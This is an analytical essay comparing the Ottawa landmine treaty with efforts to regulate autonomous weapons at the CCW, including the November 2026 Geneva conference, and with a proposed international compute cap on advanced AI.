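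Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the number of injuries in 2025. New use certainly did in Myanmar, but mines that governments have only recently begun to make or buy can't have caused many of the injuries.

Comparing the "hundreds" of casualties a week in the treaty's preamble with the 2025 figure of about 133 does not show whether the treaty reduced casualties. The preamble gave no precise figure, and the campaign's early estimates were often unreliable. Nobody knows how many people would have been hurt without the treaty, so a bad year does not show that the ban has had no effect either.

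The clearance figures are more closely connected to the treaty. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that deminers cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines. Treaty members accounted for 95 per cent of the land, as one would expect if the duty to clear mines were working. But countries that want to clear their land are also more likely to join, and donors may prefer to fund them. Three countries, Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq, were responsible for 81 per cent of the total.

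The area cleared or otherwise released as safe fell in 2025. Such a fall can happen because countries finish clearing their land. Croatia declared its clearance complete in March 2026, so it will add much less to future totals. Other members are far behind. In 2014 they aimed to finish by 2025, but the Monitor's Katrin Atkins told UN News that 2030 now seems to have replaced that target.

Stockpile destruction is the best evidence that the treaty has had an effect. The treaty set a deadline for it, members reported on it, and destroyed mines cannot be laid. A state that leaves can buy or make new mines, but that takes money and time. The effect also has clear limits. DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026) reports that governments still hold millions of mines and that some countries with large stocks remain outside the treaty.

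### The comparison with the nuclear ban

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Thakur wrote about that year, takes the same approach as the Ottawa treaty but in harder conditions. Non-nuclear states negotiated it despite opposition from the nuclear powers, and none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined. Its supporters hope that stigma will gradually change how those countries think about their arsenals.

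The mine treaty gives that hope only limited support. Its members included major producers, and they destroyed tens of millions of their own mines regardless of what non-members did. No member of the nuclear treaty had any warheads when it joined, so Groves and Bromund's complaint about banning a weapon among states that have already given it up fits the nuclear treaty much better than the mine treaty. The nuclear ban can reduce arsenals only by influencing governments outside it, and the evidence from landmines suggests this influence is weakest when a government believes its survival is at stake.

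## Whether the model suits autonomous weapons and AI

Thakur and Maley's 1999 assessment predates the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and CCW members first discussed the weapons in 2014. Later authors have compared autonomous weapons with landmines but drawn different lessons. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the ICBL, wants governments to repeat the approach they took to landmines in 1997. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think campaigners have copied the landmine campaign too closely.

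### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action*, published in 2022 with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that the CCW will never produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members had discussed them since 2014 without agreeing even on voluntary commitments. The report blames the lack of a shared goal, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and attempts to silence non-governmental organisations. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the other three were spent in closed informal sessions. In July Russia and India tried to stop campaigners from commenting on a draft text.

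Human Rights Watch therefore wants willing states to negotiate elsewhere, with majority voting, a fixed deadline and campaigners taking part. These states could convene the talks themselves, as states did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or go through the UN General Assembly, as they did for the 2017 nuclear ban. The proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people, and regulate the rest.

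The criticism of the CCW is hard to dispute, but changing the forum would not by itself give governments a shared goal. The Ottawa process secured one by giving votes only to governments that had already endorsed a ban. Organisers of a new treaty could do the same if they had a rule as simple as "no anti-personnel mines" for governments to endorse, but Rosert and Sauer doubt that autonomous weapons allow one.

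### A function that many weapons can have

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Rosert and Sauer compare autonomous weapons with mines and blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland took up the laser issue in 1986. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and relied on medical and technical evidence more than public shaming. The United States dropped its opposition and became a leading supporter. CCW members adopted the laser ban by consensus in Vienna in October 1995, at the same conference where they failed to agree on mines.

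The laser ban shows that states can agree on a prohibition under the consensus rule, even of a weapon that armies have barely begun to use. It also shows that the need for consensus can narrow a prohibition. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain wanted to cover only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the narrower version was adopted.

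Lasers and mines were objects that a treaty could define, but Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The same system may find targets by itself and wait for a person's approval to attack on one mission, then attack without approval on the next. From the outside, it may look identical to a remotely operated weapon. A ban on everything that attacks without human intervention would also cover some old and widely accepted automatic weapons, such as the last-ditch defences that have fired at incoming targets without AI for decades.

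Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury. Surgeons recognise the wounds that mines cause, and campaigners used photographs of lost limbs effectively. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted one, so nobody can tell from the body whether a human chose the target.

The legal argument against autonomous weapons is also less certain than the one against mines. Campaigners said that mines could not distinguish a soldier from a child, which was true of every mine. They have made the same argument about autonomous weapons, but Rosert and Sauer reply that even opponents accept that some uses would be lawful, and that better technology might make these weapons better at telling civilians from combatants than remotely operated ones. Autonomous weapons do violate the principle of meaningful human control, but that principle is not yet a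 binding rule of humanitarian law.

These differences would make the most successful parts of the Ottawa Convention less effective for autonomous weapons. Destroying a stockpile of these weapons would achieve little if a government could turn its remaining drones into new ones with a software update. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatize, because campaigners could photograph the damage but would struggle to prove that a machine had made the decision to attack.

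### Dignity, human control and majority voting

Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to rely less on the danger to civilians and more on human dignity. On this view, a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, however accurate it is. This argument would still hold if the technology improved, but one based on the machines' mistakes might not.

The dignity argument applies most clearly to attacks on people and hardly applies to a drone that destroys an unattended radar. Governments can also answer that killing someone with an artillery shell shows no more respect for that person. The argument would be hardest to defend if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Anyone who opposed such a weapon on grounds of dignity alone would have to accept the additional deaths, and many governments would not.

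Their second recommendation is a duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a category of weapon. Negotiators would no longer need to list which machines count as killer robots. But the duty would be much less clear than the mine ban, whose clarity made it useful against outsiders. A commander accused of losing control of a drone could reply that an operator was watching a screen. To judge that defence, an investigator would need evidence, mostly held by the military, of how long the operator had, what the screen showed and whether the operator could have stopped the attack.

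Rosert and Sauer also urge supporters to press for majority voting inside the CCW. They note that consensus is the traditional practice there, but that the convention does not necessarily require it. When they wrote, only 30 CCW members backed a ban, and no influential government had taken the lead as Canada did on mines. They thought this was too little support for a separate treaty, which they said would need about a third of all states, including some influential ones.

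Majority voting would stop one government from blocking a text, but CCW members choose which protocols to accept, so Russia or the United States could still stay out of a protocol adopted over their objections. The result would be much like a separate treaty. It would benefit from an established UN framework, but changing the voting procedure would involve a bitter fight.

### Why the campaign has had less success

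In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, a more recent paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, Kamnerdrat (2026) puts more of the blame on the campaign against autonomous weapons and finds three weaknesses in it. First, the harm from autonomous weapons is still "entirely anticipatory", unlike the visible injuries from mines, which lets opponents dismiss the campaign as futuristic. Second, the campaign has a weaker partnership with governments and has not persuaded any permanent member of the UN Security Council to give up the CCW's consensus rule, whereas public pressure moved France and Britain away from the American position on mines. Third, the campaign is divided. Academics and roboticists wanted to discuss arms races and global security, but the campaign's leaders pressed them to keep to the protection of civilians.

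The first point is becoming outdated. According to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, armies have already used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts. The evidence is still much thinner than the ICBL's, which included hospital records and survivors.

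Kamnerdrat also describes the campaign as focused on a total ban, which does not fit the mixture of prohibitions and regulations that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2022. The landmine case may support the opposite conclusion to the complaint about internal divisions, because the ICBL benefited from keeping military questions in the background. Leaving out arms races may have annoyed the experts without losing the campaign the support of many governments.

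The point about alliances is the most persuasive of the three. The mine campaign had a government willing to issue the invitation and several American allies willing to defy Washington. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 showed how much progress the newer campaign had made without either.

### The conference of November 2026

Supporters of a binding agreement arrived in Geneva with more governments behind them than ever before. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks how many states were ready to negotiate from a draft that a CCW expert group had been writing under a Dutch chair since 2024. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop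 Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, according to its headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the figure at about 100.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, arguing publicly that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The Red Cross says that law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Seven states had asked for the fastest timetable, which Løvold sets out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The other main proposals ranged from reaching a treaty more slowly to holding talks that would exclude one.

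| Proposed by | Mandate |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol in 25 days of talks during 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee handling the issue | Negotiate a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each year |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding |
| United States | Hold five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement |

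A Human Rights Watch official described the British, French and German position to Reuters. The official's account suggests that Britain has shifted somewhat since 2021, when Human Rights Watch listed it among the opponents of a binding protocol.

The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, but news agencies confirm the result. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed all the operative parts of the proposal to mark the wording as disputed. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, although few delegates seemed to know what that meant. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft text. Russia reportedly objected to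 both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the target is 2028 and states made no commitment to binding rules. Any protocol would need a further decision, which a single member could block.

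The new wording is a small advance. Under the previous mandate, the experts were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA 2025). They now have to produce the instrument itself. But the 2021 mandate had already used the word "elaborate", for "possible measures", so Russia conceded little by accepting that word now. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might see the glass as half empty.

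This result makes Rosert and Sauer's advice on voting look better. Two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members is 86, so the 98 supporters could have carried a treaty mandate if they were all members and voted in line with their statements. Instead, they kept making concessions to Russia and the United States. The conference does not really test their advice on dignity and human control, because delegates spent the week debating whether to negotiate and hardly discussed the content of a treaty. Kamnerdrat's complaint about a divided campaign does not explain the result, because the campaign had already won over most of the members and a more united one would still have faced the Russian veto.

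### A separate treaty without the main producers

The failure has strengthened the case for leaving the CCW, but mainly campaigners are calling for this. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report, attributes the calls for an outside process to civil society groups and names no government that supports them. In March, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, told Reuters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the conference failed, as Le Poidevin reported. The seven states nevertheless put their proposal to the CCW. In September 2025, a group of 42 countries had also specified talks "within the CCW".

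A separate process would start with the support of 98 states, compared with only about 50 at the start of the Ottawa process. Those 98 are roughly half the world's states, well above the third that Rosert and Sauer thought necessary. The seven proposers come from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific, which partly answers Rosert and Sauer's complaint that Western and developing countries had failed to form a coalition. Austria wrote the first draft of the mine treaty, so at least one proposer knows how to run such a process.

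But the two figures measure different commitments. Supporters of the mine ban had agreed on the rule they wanted, whereas the 98 have agreed only that some binding rule should exist. They may disagree about air defences, weapons that attack only vehicles, or how much time a human must have to intervene. Some may also want a treaty only if the main military powers join it. That would explain why they accepted such a weak text, though many may have preferred it to nothing.

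A treaty among willing states could still define human control, stop members from supplying autonomous weapons to others and complicate joint operations with allies who use them. Mine treaty members have put similar pressure on outsiders. But they also had mines of their own to destroy, whereas many governments asking for rules on autonomous weapons have few to give up. Fear of Russia also recently led governments to leave the mine treaty and take back a weapon they had already renounced. They would be reluctant to renounce one that Russia was still developing.

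### A treaty on advanced AI

Some proposals would restrict AI systems themselves, whether or not anyone uses them as weapons. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. It would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation, or "compute". The draft borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and provides for negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap.

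One advantage of a compute cap over a duty of human control is that negotiators could agree on what counted as a breach, because a number is easier to state and harder to dispute. The cap would need regular revision, though, since better methods let developers build equally capable systems with less computation.

Membership is the greater problem. When a mined country joins the Ottawa Convention and clears its land, its own people are safer even if Russia keeps laying mines in Ukraine. A compute cap would protect its members less if the leading developers stayed outside it, because its supporters fear that a developer will lose control of a very capable system and that the damage will spread across borders. A cap that covered a hundred countries but not the United States and China would restrain governments that were not building such systems and leave the leading developers free to continue.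 It would do more against smaller dangers, such as accidents or misuse within a member's territory, but those are not the main reason for a global cap.

Secret cheating would also matter more than it does for mines. A government that secretly broke a compute cap might gain a large economic or military lead, so its rivals would want proof of compliance before they limited their own compute. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but inspectors would need access to find out what the computers inside are doing, and a treaty can require only its members to grant it.

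The treaties that the draft borrows from also depended on the leading powers. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it. It let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a compute cap would burden the leading countries most. The United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

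Countries that don't lead in AI have one means of pressure that the mine campaigners lacked. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. If the supplier countries joined a cap and refused to help anyone exceed it, they could slow developers in countries that had stayed out. This would work as an embargo, with little need for stigma. The supplier countries would have to maintain it against the United States and China, on which they depend for trade and, in several cases, for defence.
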